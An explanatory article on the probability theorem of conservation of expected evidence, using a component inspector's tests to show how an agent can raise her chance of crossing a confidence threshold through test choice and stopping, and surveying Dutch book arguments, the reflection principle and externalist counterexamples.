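# Conservation of expected evidence and how an agent can still game its own confidence

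## Credences, experiments and confidence thresholds

Conservation of expected evidence is a theorem of probability theory that limits how an agent who holds beliefs in degrees can expect her confidence to change as evidence comes in. If she revises her beliefs correctly, the average of the confidence levels she might end up with equals her current level. She may expect to learn a great deal from an investigation, but she cannot expect the results, on balance, to favour the hypothesis. Probability theorists call this the law of iterated expectations. Economists build models of persuasion on it, and philosophers have used it to argue about whether people can deliberately bias an inquiry towards the conclusion they want.

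The theorem fixes the average of an agent's possible later credences, but not the chance that her credence will pass a given level. Many decisions depend on whether someone's confidence passes a set level, such as the one at which a judge convicts or an engineer signs a certificate. An agent who wants to pass such a level can make this more likely by choosing which tests to run and when to stop, even while drawing the right conclusion from every result.

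### Credences and how they change

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core norms for credences, the first of which is that they obey the probability axioms. If exactly one of a list of possibilities must be true, the agent's credences in them must be non-negative and sum to 1, and its credence in any proposition must equal the sum of its credences in the possibilities where that proposition is true.

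The second norm, conditionalization, governs how the agent changes her credences when she learns some evidence. She drops to zero her credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they again sum to 1. This preserves their ratios. If she thought one surviving possibility twice as likely as another, she still does, since the evidence is true in both and gives her no reason to shift between them. An agent who satisfies both norms is a coherent Bayesian, named after Thomas Bayes, whose theorem underlies the method. Her credence before learning the evidence is her prior and her credence afterward is her posterior, so the posterior from one test serves as the prior for the next.

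Bayesians disagree about whether anything beyond coherence constrains an agent's initial credences. Conservation of expected evidence holds either way, because it relates an agent's later credences to her present ones, wherever those came from.

For example, suppose an inspector must decide whether to sign off a component, which is either sound or faulty. Her prior that it is sound is 0.5, and her job's rules let her sign once her credence reaches 0.8. She has a weak test that returns a verdict of "sound" or "faulty" and is right with probability 2/3 whichever state the component is in. Before she runs the test, there are four possible combinations of state and verdict, and a "sound" verdict changes her credences in them as follows.

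| Component | Verdict | Credence before the test | After zeroing | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | "sound" | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Sound | "faulty" | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty | "sound" | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Faulty | "faulty" | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The two surviving possibilities had credences of 1/3 and 1/6, which sum to 1/2, so she doubles both. Her posterior that the component is sound is 2/3. The same calculation in symbols, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence, is

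P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3.

### Odds and repeated tests

Redrawing the table for every new verdict would be tedious, and there is a shorter route through odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1 and a credence of 0.8 to odds of 4. To turn odds back into a credence, one divides them by themselves plus 1. The effect of a piece of evidence then depends on a single number, the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bayes's theorem, in the odds form found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), reads

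posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

For a medical test that comes back positive, the likelihood ratio is the test's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate. Likewise, the inspector's weak test gives a "sound" verdict with probability 2/3 if the component is sound and 1/3 if it is faulty, so that verdict has a likelihood ratio of 2 and doubles her odds. A "faulty" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1/2 and halves them. One "sound" verdict therefore raises her odds from 1 to 2, a credence of 2/3, as in the table.

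She can also repeat the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that when the results of several experiments are independent of one another given each hypothesis, the probability of all the results together is the product of their separate probabilities, so the likelihood ratios multiply too. After any run of weak tests, the inspector's odds are 2 raised to the power d, where d is the number of "sound" verdicts minus the number of "faulty" ones. A lead of two gives odds of 4, or a credence of 0.8, which is exactly what she needs to sign. The order and total number of verdicts don't matter, so six "sound" verdicts and four "faulty" ones give her the same credence as two "sound" verdicts alone.

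| Lead of "sound" over "faulty" verdicts | Odds | Credence that the component is sound |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1/4 | 0.2 |
| −1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 8/9 |

Independence here means that, given the state of the component, the verdict of one run does not change the probabilities for another. Each verdict is still evidence about the next, because the inspector does not know that state. One "sound" verdict makes her more confident that the component is sound, which raises her probability of a second "sound" verdict from 1/2 to 5/9. The condition would fail if, say, a scratch on the component caused the same error in both runs. In the extreme case, where the second run is certain to repeat the first verdict, it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence.

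The weak test is one of many experiments she might run. For the theorem, an experiment is any source of evidence, and its full description is the probability of each result if the hypothesis is true and the probability of each result if it is false. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a criminal investigation in this way. A prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. Together, these decisions amount to choosing one set of probabilities for the results if the defendant is guilty and another if the defendant is innocent. Experiments range from worthless ones, whose results are equally probable either way, to the decisive test, which reveals for certain whether the hypothesis is true.

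### The average and the spread

Before the inspector runs a test, she does not know what her posterior will be, but she does know which values it could take and how likely each one is. The posterior is therefore a random quantity, and its expectation is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. With a prior of 0.5, she gives the verdict "sound" a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2. Her credence after one weak test will be either 2/3 or 1/3, each with probability 1/2, so its expectation is 0.5, which equals her prior.

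The probabilities in that calculation have to be her own. A supplier who knows for certain that the component is sound gives the "sound" verdict a probability of 2/3, so he expects the inspector's credence to rise to 5/9 on average. He is right, and this doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns what an agent can expect of her own credences given what she knows now.

The posterior also has a spread, which depends on the experiment. The table below compares five plans the inspector could adopt. The standard deviation is a common measure of how far the possible values lie from their average. In the plans with several tests, she reads all the verdicts together.

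| Plan | Possible later credences, with their probabilities | Average | Standard deviation | Chance of reaching 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.5 (1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| One weak test | 2/3 (1/2), 1/3 (1/2) | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Two weak tests | 0.8 (5/18), 0.5 (8/18), 0.2 (5/18) | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Three weak tests | 8/9 (1/6), 2/3 (1/3), 1/3 (1/3), 1/9 (1/6) | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Decisive test | 1 (1/2), 0 (1/2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

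The average is the same in every row, but the chance that she is allowed to sign ranges from zero to one half. The puzzle is that the inspector cannot change the credence she expects to have, yet she has considerable control over whether she gets to sign.

The threshold, the fixed credence c at which an agent gains something, makes this control possible. A credence of 0.79 is no more useful to the inspector than one of 0.2, since she may not sign at either. She can therefore risk a much lower credence for some probability of crossing (reaching or passing the threshold) without reducing her chance of signing. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out more generally that Bayes's rule constrains only the expectation of the posterior, not the rest of its distribution. Their prosecutor benefits because the judge would acquit by default. Evidence that makes her surer of innocence doesn't change the verdict,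 while evidence that makes her sure enough of guilt wins him a conviction.

More information can lower the chance of reaching the threshold. Three weak tests tell the inspector more than two and spread her posterior more widely, but they give her a smaller chance of signing, 0.17 against 0.28. With an odd number of verdicts, "sound" cannot lead by exactly two, so she needs all three to be "sound", which takes her past the threshold to 8/9. The confidence beyond 0.8 does not help her sign. An inspector who cares only about signing would prefer plans that land her on the threshold or barely past it, though even the best possible plan gives her only a 0.625 chance, because the average of her posterior is fixed.

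An agent can also influence her confidence by choosing when to stop inquiring. In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, the philosopher Salow considers someone who wants her evidence to give 0.9 support to the proposition that she is popular, and who doesn't care about any other difference in support. She could keep inquiring until the support first passes 0.9, then stop. Statisticians call this optional stopping, which means deciding whether to collect more data based on the data already seen. The policy raises her chance of getting what she wants, but it may still be unbiased in Salow's sense. Salow counts an inquiry as biased towards a proposition only if the expected change in the proposition's support is positive.

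### Gaming, self-deception and concealment

An agent games her confidence when she chooses experiments or stopping points because they make her more likely to cross a confidence threshold, while still updating correctly on whatever she finds. The inspector games her confidence if she runs two weak tests instead of three because she wants to sign. This may or may not be objectionable, but it differs from several cruder ways of reaching a desired belief.

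One of these is wishful thinking, in which wanting a conclusion distorts how someone weighs the evidence. A wishful inspector might treat a "sound" verdict as though its likelihood ratio were 4, which would take her to 0.8 after a single test. Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, separates the motive for an investigation from how it is carried out. A parent who cannot sleep for worry telephones to check that a child has arrived safely, in order to be able to believe it. The call is still an honest inquiry, since the parent would believe bad news too. Kelly also argues that a perfectly rational believer could make a policy of re-examining questions only where the present evidence is unwelcome. Her beliefs would drift towards the ones she finds useful, while each of them would fit her evidence at every moment.

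The definition also excludes hypnosis and brainwashing, because they change a belief without supplying evidence for it. Tricks that exploit known flaws in one's reasoning are excluded too, such as Salow's example of printing the case for a claim in a clean font on good paper and the case against it in Comic Sans.

Another route is to change the facts. Kelly borrows a case from the philosopher Richard Feldman in which someone can win money by believing that his office lights are on, so he turns them on. The inspector could similarly repair the component. Her credence would rightly rise, but, unlike in gaming, she would have changed the component she was asked to assess.

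Tampering with memory is harder to distinguish from gaming, because the agent may respond sensibly to her evidence at each moment. Salow imagines a woman who asks a friend to tell her in a year that she is popular, knowing that she will have forgotten the request by then. The friend's words will reassure her, but only because she has lost the information that would have made them worthless as evidence. A coherent Bayesian who keeps all her evidence cannot reassure herself this way.

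Lying and concealment change the information that reaches the person who has to be convinced. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the prosecutor can design the investigation however he likes but must by law report its full outcome. The inspector is in effect both prosecutor and judge. If she gets a "faulty" verdict and writes "sound" on the form, she may deceive her employer, but her own credence is still 1/3.

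Having someone else conceal the result does not help her either, as long as she knows about it. Suppose a colleague runs the weak test once and has agreed to report only a "sound" verdict. If the inspector hears nothing, she knows that the verdict was "faulty", and her credence falls to 1/3 just as if she had read it herself. Salow makes the same point about asking a well-informed friend to tell you if you are popular and otherwise stay silent.

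## Why the expected posterior equals the prior

One weak test moves the inspector's credence to 2/3 or 1/3 with equal probability, so the average is the 0.5 she started from. The expected posterior equals the prior for every experiment, not just symmetrical ones like this, and the proof takes only a few lines.

### The proof

Take an experiment with two possible results, E and not-E. If the hypothesis H is true, exactly one of these results occurs alongside it, so the probability axioms give

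P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E).

An agent who conditionalizes moves to a credence of P(H and E) / P(E) on learning E. Multiplying that posterior by P(E) gives back P(H and E), and the same goes for not-E. Therefore

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E).

The right-hand side is the expected posterior. When the inspector learns a verdict, she divides her joint credence in the hypothesis and that verdict by the probability of the verdict. When she averages over the possible verdicts beforehand, she multiplies by the same probability, which cancels the division.

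It follows that if E would raise her credence in H, not-E must lower it. In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described prosecutors who ignored this. They treated both fear and calm as proof of a prisoner's guilt, because witches were supposed to feign innocence. But if fear is evidence of guilt, calm must be evidence of innocence. A prosecutor could consistently treat both terror and one particular kind of calm as evidence of guilt only if some other behaviour he might have seen would have counted in the prisoner's favour.

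The proof extends to any number of results, provided that exactly one of them must occur. Huttegger (2013), in *In Defense of Reflection*, gives the general form for results E₁ to Eₙ:

P(H) = P(H given E₁) × P(E₁) + … + P(H given Eₙ) × P(Eₙ).

A gauge that measures the length of a crack could show any value in a range. Each exact value has probability zero, so the inspector cannot calculate the posterior by dividing by the probability of the reading. Mathematicians instead define the posterior as a quantity that depends only on the reading and meets one condition. For any set of readings, the expectation of the posterior, counting only the readings in that set, must equal the probability that H is true and the reading falls in the set. When the set contains every possible reading, this means that the expected posterior equals the prior. The version for any uncertain quantity, such as the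 length of the crack, is called the law of total expectation: the expected value of one's later estimate equals one's present estimate.

The proof holds whichever experiment the agent runs and whatever her reason for running it. The inspector may pick a test because she thinks it reliable, because it is cheap or because she badly wants to sign, and the average of her possible posteriors is still 0.5. Tossing a coin to choose between two tests doesn't change the average, since she would be averaging two averages that both equal 0.5.

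### Credence as a martingale

The law applies again after every result, with the latest posterior as the new prior. If the inspector's first verdict is "sound", her credence is 2/3. She then assigns a probability of 5/9 to a second "sound" verdict, which would raise her credence to 0.8, and 4/9 to a "faulty" verdict, which would return it to 0.5. Her expected posterior is therefore 5/9 × 0.8 + 4/9 × 0.5 = 2/3.

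If Cₙ is her credence after n results, then

the expectation of Cₙ₊₁, given the first n results, = Cₙ.

A sequence with this property is a martingale. Another example is the wealth of a gambler who makes only fair bets, because whatever has happened so far, his expected wealth after the next bet equals his current wealth. Applying the property to each test in turn shows that, before any testing, the inspector's expected credence after n tests equals her original credence.

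She can even choose each test based on earlier results, because the law holds at every step whichever test she picks. Suppose she plans to stop if the verdict is "sound" but to repeat the test once if it is "faulty". She will then finish at 2/3 with probability 1/2, at 0.5 with probability 2/9, or at 0.2 with probability 5/18. She therefore has a 72 percent chance of finishing at least as confident as she began. The average is still 0.5, because the repeat that might raise her confidence from 1/3 to 0.5 might also lower it to 0.2.

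### Size against probability

Rearranging the formula for two results shows what an agent has to give up for a good chance of confirmation. If E is the favourable result, then

rise after E × P(E) = fall after not-E × P(not-E).

A likely rise is therefore balanced by an unlikely but much larger fall. Say the inspector is 0.9 confident that a different component is sound and has a basic stress test for it. A sound component passes with probability 0.99, but a faulty one passes with probability 0.59. Her probability of a pass is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95.

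| Result | Probability | Credence afterward | Change | Change × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.95 | 0.938 | +0.038 | +0.036 |
| Fail | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.72 | −0.036 |

A pass is 19 times as likely as a failure, and the fall in confidence after a failure is 19 times as large as the rise after a pass. Passing is weak evidence that a component is sound because most faulty components also pass, but failing is much stronger evidence of a fault because sound components hardly ever fail.

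The law fixes the average of the posterior but not its median or spread. In the stress test, the inspector has a 95 percent chance of becoming more confident. The median of her later credence, the value it is as likely to fall below as to exceed, is 0.938, which is above her prior. She can therefore reasonably "expect" to be more confident in the everyday sense, even though the probability-weighted average of her later credence equals her prior. The comparison of her testing plans showed that the spread can also vary.

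The law does not generally hold for log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, either. Many people measure evidence in log-odds because independent results then add instead of multiplying. In the inspector's repeated weak tests, the lead of "sound" over "faulty" verdicts is the base-2 logarithm of her odds. From a lead of 1, the next verdict takes her to 2 with probability 5/9 or to 0 with probability 4/9, so her expected lead rises to 10/9 while her expected credence stays at 2/3. From a lead of −1, her expected lead falls to −10/9. The logarithm stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so the step from 2/3 up to 0.8 is as large in log-odds as the step from 2/3 down to 0.5, though it is smaller in credence.

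With plain odds, the expected value rises for both hypotheses. From a lead of 1, the expected odds that the component is sound rise from 2 to 8/3, and the expected odds that it is faulty rise from 1/2 to 7/12. An agent who tracked her confidence in odds could correctly expect the number to rise for any hypothesis she was about to test with an informative experiment. The rise would come from the odds scale, since her average credence would not change.

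### What happens if the hypothesis is true

The supplier who knows the component is sound expects the inspector's credence to average 5/9 after one weak test (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3). Someone who knew it was faulty would expect 4/9. The inspector thinks the two states are equally likely, so her expectation is halfway between, at 1/2.

Evidence tends to push a coherent agent towards the truth in this way whenever the experiment is informative. Let V be the variance of the posterior, which is the square of its standard deviation. Then

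expected posterior if H is true = prior + V / prior,

expected posterior if H is false = prior − V / (1 − prior).

Among the results that would leave her at some credence x, she gives H a probability of x, so the probability that she ends at x and H is true is x times the probability that she ends at x. Multiplying this by x and summing over all values of x gives the expected square of the posterior, which equals the squared prior plus V. Dividing by the prior gives the formula for the case where H is true. For the weak test, V is 1/36, and the formula gives 1/2 + 1/18 = 5/9.

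When she weights the two formulas by her credences in H and in not-H, the rise and the fall each come to V and cancel. The law may seem wrong to someone with a firm opinion because she expects her confidence to rise if she is right, and she thinks she probably is. Suppose an inspector is 0.9 confident before the stress test that a component is sound. If it is sound, her expected credence afterward is 0.93, and if it is faulty, 0.63. The fall of 0.27 is less likely than the rise of 0.03, but it is large enough to offset it.

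### Why coherence demands it

The proof assumes that the agent will conditionalize. The traditional objection to expecting to become more confident is that someone who does would accept bets that are certain to lose her money.

Suppose the inspector has a credence of 0.5 today that a component is sound, and foresees having a credence of 0.6 tomorrow. Today she considers 0.5 a fair price for a bet that pays one unit if the component is sound, so she sells one to a bookmaker at that price. Tomorrow she considers 0.6 fair and buys it back. The bets cancel, and she loses 0.1 whether or not the component is sound. Her trades form a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

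The bookmaker can do this even if he cannot tell whether her credence will rise or fall. The wishful inspector jumps from 0.5 to 0.8 after a single "sound" verdict. If she moves correctly to 1/3 after a "faulty" one, her expected later credence is 17/30, about 0.57. If the bookmaker only buys the bet from her today and sells it back after the test, he loses money when the verdict is "faulty". So today he also sells her a contract that pays an amount equal to her credence after the test. She values it at its expected payout, so she pays 17/30. After the test, the contract pays exactly enough for her to buy back the bet. She has received 1/2 and paid 17/30, so she loses 1/15 whatever the verdict. The same scheme works against any agent whose expected later credence exceeds her present one, and it works with the trades reversed when the expected credence is lower.

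It would not catch an inspector who overreacts equally in both directions, going to 0.8 after "sound" and 0.2 after "faulty". Her expected credence is 0.5, as the law requires, though she does not conditionalize. David Lewis devised an argument that covers her too, which Gallow sets out step by step in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*. Before the test, she sells the bookmaker a bet on soundness at her fair price of 2/3, and the bet lapses unless the verdict is "sound". If the verdict is "sound", she buys the bet back at 0.8 and loses 2/15. If the verdict is "faulty", the bet lapses and she breaks even. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, adds a side bet on the verdict, so that here she loses 1/15 either way.

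These arguments need several assumptions. The agent must be willing to buy or sell bets at the price her credence implies, which Gallow ensures by assuming that she values money linearly and is not averse to risk. The truth of the hypothesis must not depend on whether she bets. She must also be able to foresee the change in her credence, or at least have a settled way of responding to evidence. Gallow gives the example of someone whose credence drops from 0.6 to 0.4 because of new evidence, and who loses 0.2 through bets she makes along the way. This is not irrational, because the evidence might have raised her credence instead, so a bookmaker who knew no more than she did could not have planned the loss.

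Critics have also questioned what a sure loss would prove. Briggs mentions an objection from Isaac Levi and others that an agent who saw the scheme coming would refuse the first bet. David Christensen argued that a clash between someone's credences at different times is no more irrational than a disagreement between two people. Briggs replies that inference and planning require a person's earlier and later selves to cohere better than two strangers would. Huttegger, following Frank Ramsey, treats the loss as a sign that the agent puts two prices on what is, by her own standards, the same bet. On this reading, the inspector's current credence already conflicts with her plan for revising it, so Christensen's comparison with two people has less force. However, a Dutch book doesn't show which of the two she should change. If she expects a drug to distort her judgment tomorrow, she has no reason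 to adopt the distorted credence now.

The statistician Michael Goldstein derived the law from a principle about preferences over time. Troffaes and Goldstein (2013), in *A Note on the Temporal Sure Preference Principle*, state the principle: if you are sure that you will prefer one option to another at a later time, you should not strictly prefer the other now. Suppose the inspector will have to name a number after the test and pay a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if the component is sound and 0 if it is faulty. She will then want to name her credence, because that minimizes the penalty she expects at that time. But if her later credence will on average exceed her present credence by δ, she would now prefer to name her later credence minus δ, which lowers the penalty she expects today by δ². To avoid this conflict, δ must be zero. For the wishful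 inspector δ is 1/15, so naming a number 1/15 below her later credence would lower the penalty she expects today by 1/225.

Huttegger also uses squared error to defend the law, but treats the error as a measure of inaccuracy instead of a fine. This defence should appeal to those who doubt that betting has much to do with rational belief.

### From martingales to "conservation of expected evidence"

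Mathematicians knew the law long before it had its present name. According to *Doob at Lyon* (Locker, 2009), Paul Lévy showed in 1936 that the probability of an event equals the expectation of the probability it will have once some other quantity is known. Jean Ville introduced the term "martingale" in his 1939 thesis. Joseph Doob developed the general theory from 1940, and at a conference in Lyon in 1948 he applied it to Bayesian estimation. He proved that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian's estimate of an unknown parameter converges to the true value with probability 1. Lévy, who was at the conference, later wrote that he learned only in 1950 that martingales were the processes he had been studying since 1935.

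Goldstein brought the idea to bear on an individual's beliefs about her own future beliefs in "The Prevision of a Prevision" (1983), "prevision" being another word for expectation. A year later the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle, which can be written as

P(H given that my later credence in H will be r) = r.

An agent who obeys the reflection principle treats her future self as an expert. Averaging both sides of the principle's equation over the possible values of r gives conservation of expected evidence, but reflection is stronger. The inspector who overreacts in both directions satisfies conservation but violates reflection. If she learned today only that her credence after the test would be 0.8, she could infer that the verdict would be "sound", which supports a credence of just 2/3.

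Briggs proves that a coherent agent obeys the reflection principle if she is certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence. H has probability r given each result that would bring her credence in H to r, so it also has probability r given that one of those results occurs. Huttegger shows that the principle is the martingale property applied to the step from an agent's later credence to the truth. It can therefore cover cases where she cannot describe in advance what she will learn, such as when she only plans to think about a topic. Van Fraassen's critics pointed to people who foresee losing their judgment, as Ulysses did with the Sirens. The argument over what reflection requires has continued, and in *Reflection and conditionalization*, van Fraassen (2023) responds to the philosopher Michael Rescorla on how reflection relates to Dutch books.

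The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name "conservation of expected evidence" in 2007 for a law he acknowledged was not new. He concluded from it that no plan can entitle someone to expect, on average, higher confidence in a fixed proposition than she has now. With the qualifications "fixed" and "on average", this is correct for a coherent Bayesian. "Fixed" is needed because the inspector could raise her credence by repairing the component, and "on average" is needed because of plans like the stress test.

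Yudkowsky also concluded that you can seek evidence only to test a theory, never to confirm it, which is a stronger claim than the law supports. An inspector who picks the stress test because it has a 95 percent chance of raising her confidence is seeking confirmation in the ordinary sense, and she will probably get it. One early commenter replied that you can change the probability distribution of your future beliefs, though not its mean. If you are 50 percent confident that a ball is under a cup, you can lift the cup and be sure of ending at 0 or 100 percent. The commenter thought the whole skill of testing a hypothesis was getting this distribution into the right shape.

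## When the law does not apply

The proof in the last section is arithmetic, so any apparent counterexample must break one of its conditions. The hypothesis must not depend on what the agent does or believes. She must be able to tell what her evidence is, conditionalize on it and keep it. She must also have worked out the consequences of her beliefs, and her credences must add up properly over infinitely many possibilities. The law still applies if she has a bad prior or is mistaken about a test's reliability, because it concerns only what she expects given her own credences.

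### Hypotheses that depend on the agent

The law applies to one fixed proposition at a time. Suppose the inspector can repair the component overnight and the repair always works. If she is certain that she will do it, she is already certain that the component will be sound tomorrow, though her credence that it is sound today stays at 0.5. The law holds for both propositions. The repair seems to violate it only if one compares her credence today that the component is sound today with her credence tomorrow that it is sound tomorrow.

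If she thinks she is 40 percent likely to make the repair, her credence that the component will be sound tomorrow is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Her decision then works like a test result, because her credence rises to 1 if she decides to repair the component and falls to 0.5 if she decides not to, and the average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.7. Some philosophers, including Isaac Levi, deny that people can have credences about an act while they are deliberating about it. On that view, she has no prior for the law to apply to until she has decided.

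Self-fulfilling predictions work the same way. An analyst whose warnings can start a bank run will become more confident that a bank will fail when she decides to publish a warning about it. Her earlier credence should already have accounted for the chance that she would publish it.

An act can also be evidence about something it does not affect. Suppose the inspector tends to order an X-ray only for components that already look good to her, and her eye is fairly reliable. When she notices herself ordering one, her credence might rise from 0.5 to 0.6. She cannot expect the X-ray result to raise it further, and the rise from ordering balances the fall she would have had from not ordering. She also cannot raise her credence by ordering X-rays for that purpose, because she would know that the order had a different cause from her usual ones and was no longer a sign that the component looked good.

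The philosopher Hilary Greaves describes people whose credences change the facts. Bob is about to leap over a chasm, and confidence helps him so much that his chance of clearing it equals his credence that he will. If he is sure that a pep talk will leave him 0.9 confident, he should be 0.9 confident already, as the law requires. Alice hopes for a promotion from an insecure boss who dislikes confident people, so her chance of promotion is 1 − x, where x is her credence that she will get it.

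Suppose Alice knows that a flattering friend will have raised her credence to 0.9 by the time her boss decides. Her chance of promotion will then be 0.1, so her credence today should be 0.1. She is right to expect her later credence to be far above her present one, because her later confidence will lower her chance. If she still knows then how her boss chooses, her credence of 0.9 will be incoherent, since she could infer from it that she will probably be passed over. If she knows both her own credence and how her boss chooses, the only credence she can hold without having to revise it is 0.5.

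### Memory and self-control

Suppose the inspector has read a "faulty" verdict, which lowers her credence to 1/3, and knows that in a month she will have forgotten it and gone back to 0.5. She can expect her credence to rise, but the law doesn't apply because forgetting isn't conditionalization. The law still holds between her credence before the test and her credence a month later, which are both 0.5.

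Selective forgetting can raise the average even from that starting point. If she remembers "sound" verdicts but forgets "faulty" ones so completely that she doesn't know she ran a test, she will finish at 2/3 or 0.5 with equal probability, which averages 7/12. This works only if she also forgets that her memory is selective. Otherwise the gap in her memory would reveal a "faulty" verdict, just as the colleague's silence did when he or she reported only "sound" ones.

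A drug can make the law fail without erasing any memories. David Christensen imagined one that makes people confident they can fly. Someone who has just taken it can predict that her confidence will rise, but the rise will not come from conditionalizing on evidence.

Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, describe a milder failure of control. A person's brother is competing for a music prize, and will get into music school with probability 0.9 if he wins and 0.1 if he loses. The person cares so much that they can only have a credence of 0, 0.5 or 1 that he will get in. The best plan on one standard measure of accuracy is to adopt credence 1 after a win and 0 after a loss. If the brother is 50 percent likely to win, the errors cancel and the expected later credence equals the prior of 0.5. But if he were 70 percent likely to win, the prior would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1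 = 0.66, while the expected later credence would be 0.7.

In the philosopher Frank Arntzenius's Shangri-La example, an agent with a perfect memory breaks the law. Guardians toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveller will reach Shangri-La through the mountains (heads) or by sea (tails). If she comes by sea, on her arrival the guardians replace her memories of the voyage with false memories of the mountains. If the coin lands heads, she is certain of this while she is on the mountain road, but she knows that her credence in heads will fall to 0.5 at the gates, because she would have the same memories either way. She will have forgotten nothing, but she will no longer be able to rule out that her memories are false. The law therefore requires an agent to be sure that her memory is accurate, as well as to have a good memory.

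One might reply that she should stay certain, because a genuine memory is conclusive evidence even if a false one would feel the same. But then her credence in heads would end at 1 after heads and 0.5 after tails, so before the toss she could expect it to average 0.75.

### Evidence the agent cannot recognize

Salow argues that this kind of result shows something is wrong with the underlying view of evidence. On that view, a form of externalism, people's evidence can include facts about the world, and they cannot always tell which facts it includes. For example, someone who looks at a red wall in good light has conclusive evidence that it is red. If she instead looks at a white wall under a red lamp, she has no such evidence, though she cannot tell the difference between the two cases.

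Suppose a woman who wants to feel popular has a friend who knows whether she is. She asks him to paint a white wall red if she is popular and to shine a red light on it if she isn't. If she is popular, she looks at the wall, sees that it is red, and becomes certain of her popularity. If she isn't, she learns nothing new from looking, and her confidence stays the same. If she starts with 0.5 confidence that she is popular, her expected confidence after looking is 0.75, and her confidence cannot fall. Salow finds it absurd that she could reassure herself this way, and concludes that people's evidence always settles what their evidence is. Salow calls this the access principle.

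In *The Value of Biased Information*, Das (2023) describes a case where an agent's credence is certain to rise. She is 0.99 confident that a wall is red and made of sandalwood, and she is about to look at it and smell it. The wall might instead be white sandalwood under a red light, or red ordinary wood smeared with sandalwood perfume. She learns a fact from each sense if it works and nothing if it is fooled.

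| The wall | Prior | What her evidence leaves open | Credence in red sandalwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red sandalwood | 0.99 | Red sandalwood only | 1 |
| White sandalwood, red light | 0.005 | Red or white sandalwood | 0.995 |
| Red ordinary wood, perfume | 0.005 | Red sandalwood or red ordinary wood | 0.995 |

The proof breaks down at the step where multiplication cancels division, which requires the probability of receiving a piece of evidence to equal the probability that it is true. Here, "the wall is sandalwood" is true with probability 0.995, but it is her total evidence with probability only 0.005. The three possible bodies of evidence overlap, since all of them allow for red sandalwood, so every update raises its probability. She could restore the law by conditionalizing on the fact that she had received exactly this evidence, from which she could infer that the wall was white. But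 if externalists are right, she cannot do so, because she can't tell that the light is misleading.

Salow proves that the law holds if the access principle does, assuming that evidence is always true, agents lose no information, and a few other idealizations. Conversely, any failure of the principle would in theory let someone bias an inquiry. Das concludes from the same structure that if externalism is true and people should conditionalize, free evidence is not always worth gathering and using. This contradicts a popular view about the value of information.

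Salow's argument depends on readers finding the wall scheme absurd, and Salow concedes that some will accept biased inquiry instead. The access principle is also hard to reconcile with the view that only truths can be evidence. On that view, a rational person who has been fooled can lack a piece of evidence without realizing it, but the principle implies that her evidence would show that she lacks it. Both sides can accept the law, because they disagree about whether real evidence satisfies one of its assumptions.

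The dispute matters in practice because people do seem able to predict how evidence will move them. Derek Parfit suggested that someone who wants to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow replies that such a reader already expects a one-sided case, so it should move her towards belief only if it is stronger than she expected, just as a juror should wait for the defence even after a good speech by the prosecution. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, says he could still predict that reading Steven Pinker would make him more optimistic about the economic system and that reading Thomas Piketty would make him less so.

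Dorst argues that such shifts can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, that is, when the agent should be unsure how much confidence it justifies. In his main example, a word search, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string such as P?A?ET can be completed to make an English word (it can, as "planet"). A fair coin toss determines whether the string is completable, and she knows that she finds a word in half of the cases where there is one. In a standard model, she learns only whether she has found a word. In Dorst's model, her credence also responds to how word-like the string is, though she cannot tell for certain whether it is word-like.

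| Case | Probability | Credence in a word, standard model | Credence in a word, Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A word she misses | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A word she finds | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 7/12 |

The credences in Dorst's model are never further from the truth than the standard ones, and they are closer when Haley misses a word. She should therefore want to update as his model describes, even though she can expect to become more confident that there is a word.

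Dorst also proves that nobody can make a Dutch book against Haley. The bookmaker's scheme in the last section doesn't work on her because it requires the agent to buy back a bet at a price equal to her later credence, and Haley doesn't know what credence her evidence supports. If the bookmaker announces that credence after a failed search, she learns whether there is a word, since 1/3 means that there isn't and 2/3 means that there is. If he doesn't announce it and there is no word, she values the bet at 1/3 but expects to pay 4/9 on average, so she refuses to buy.

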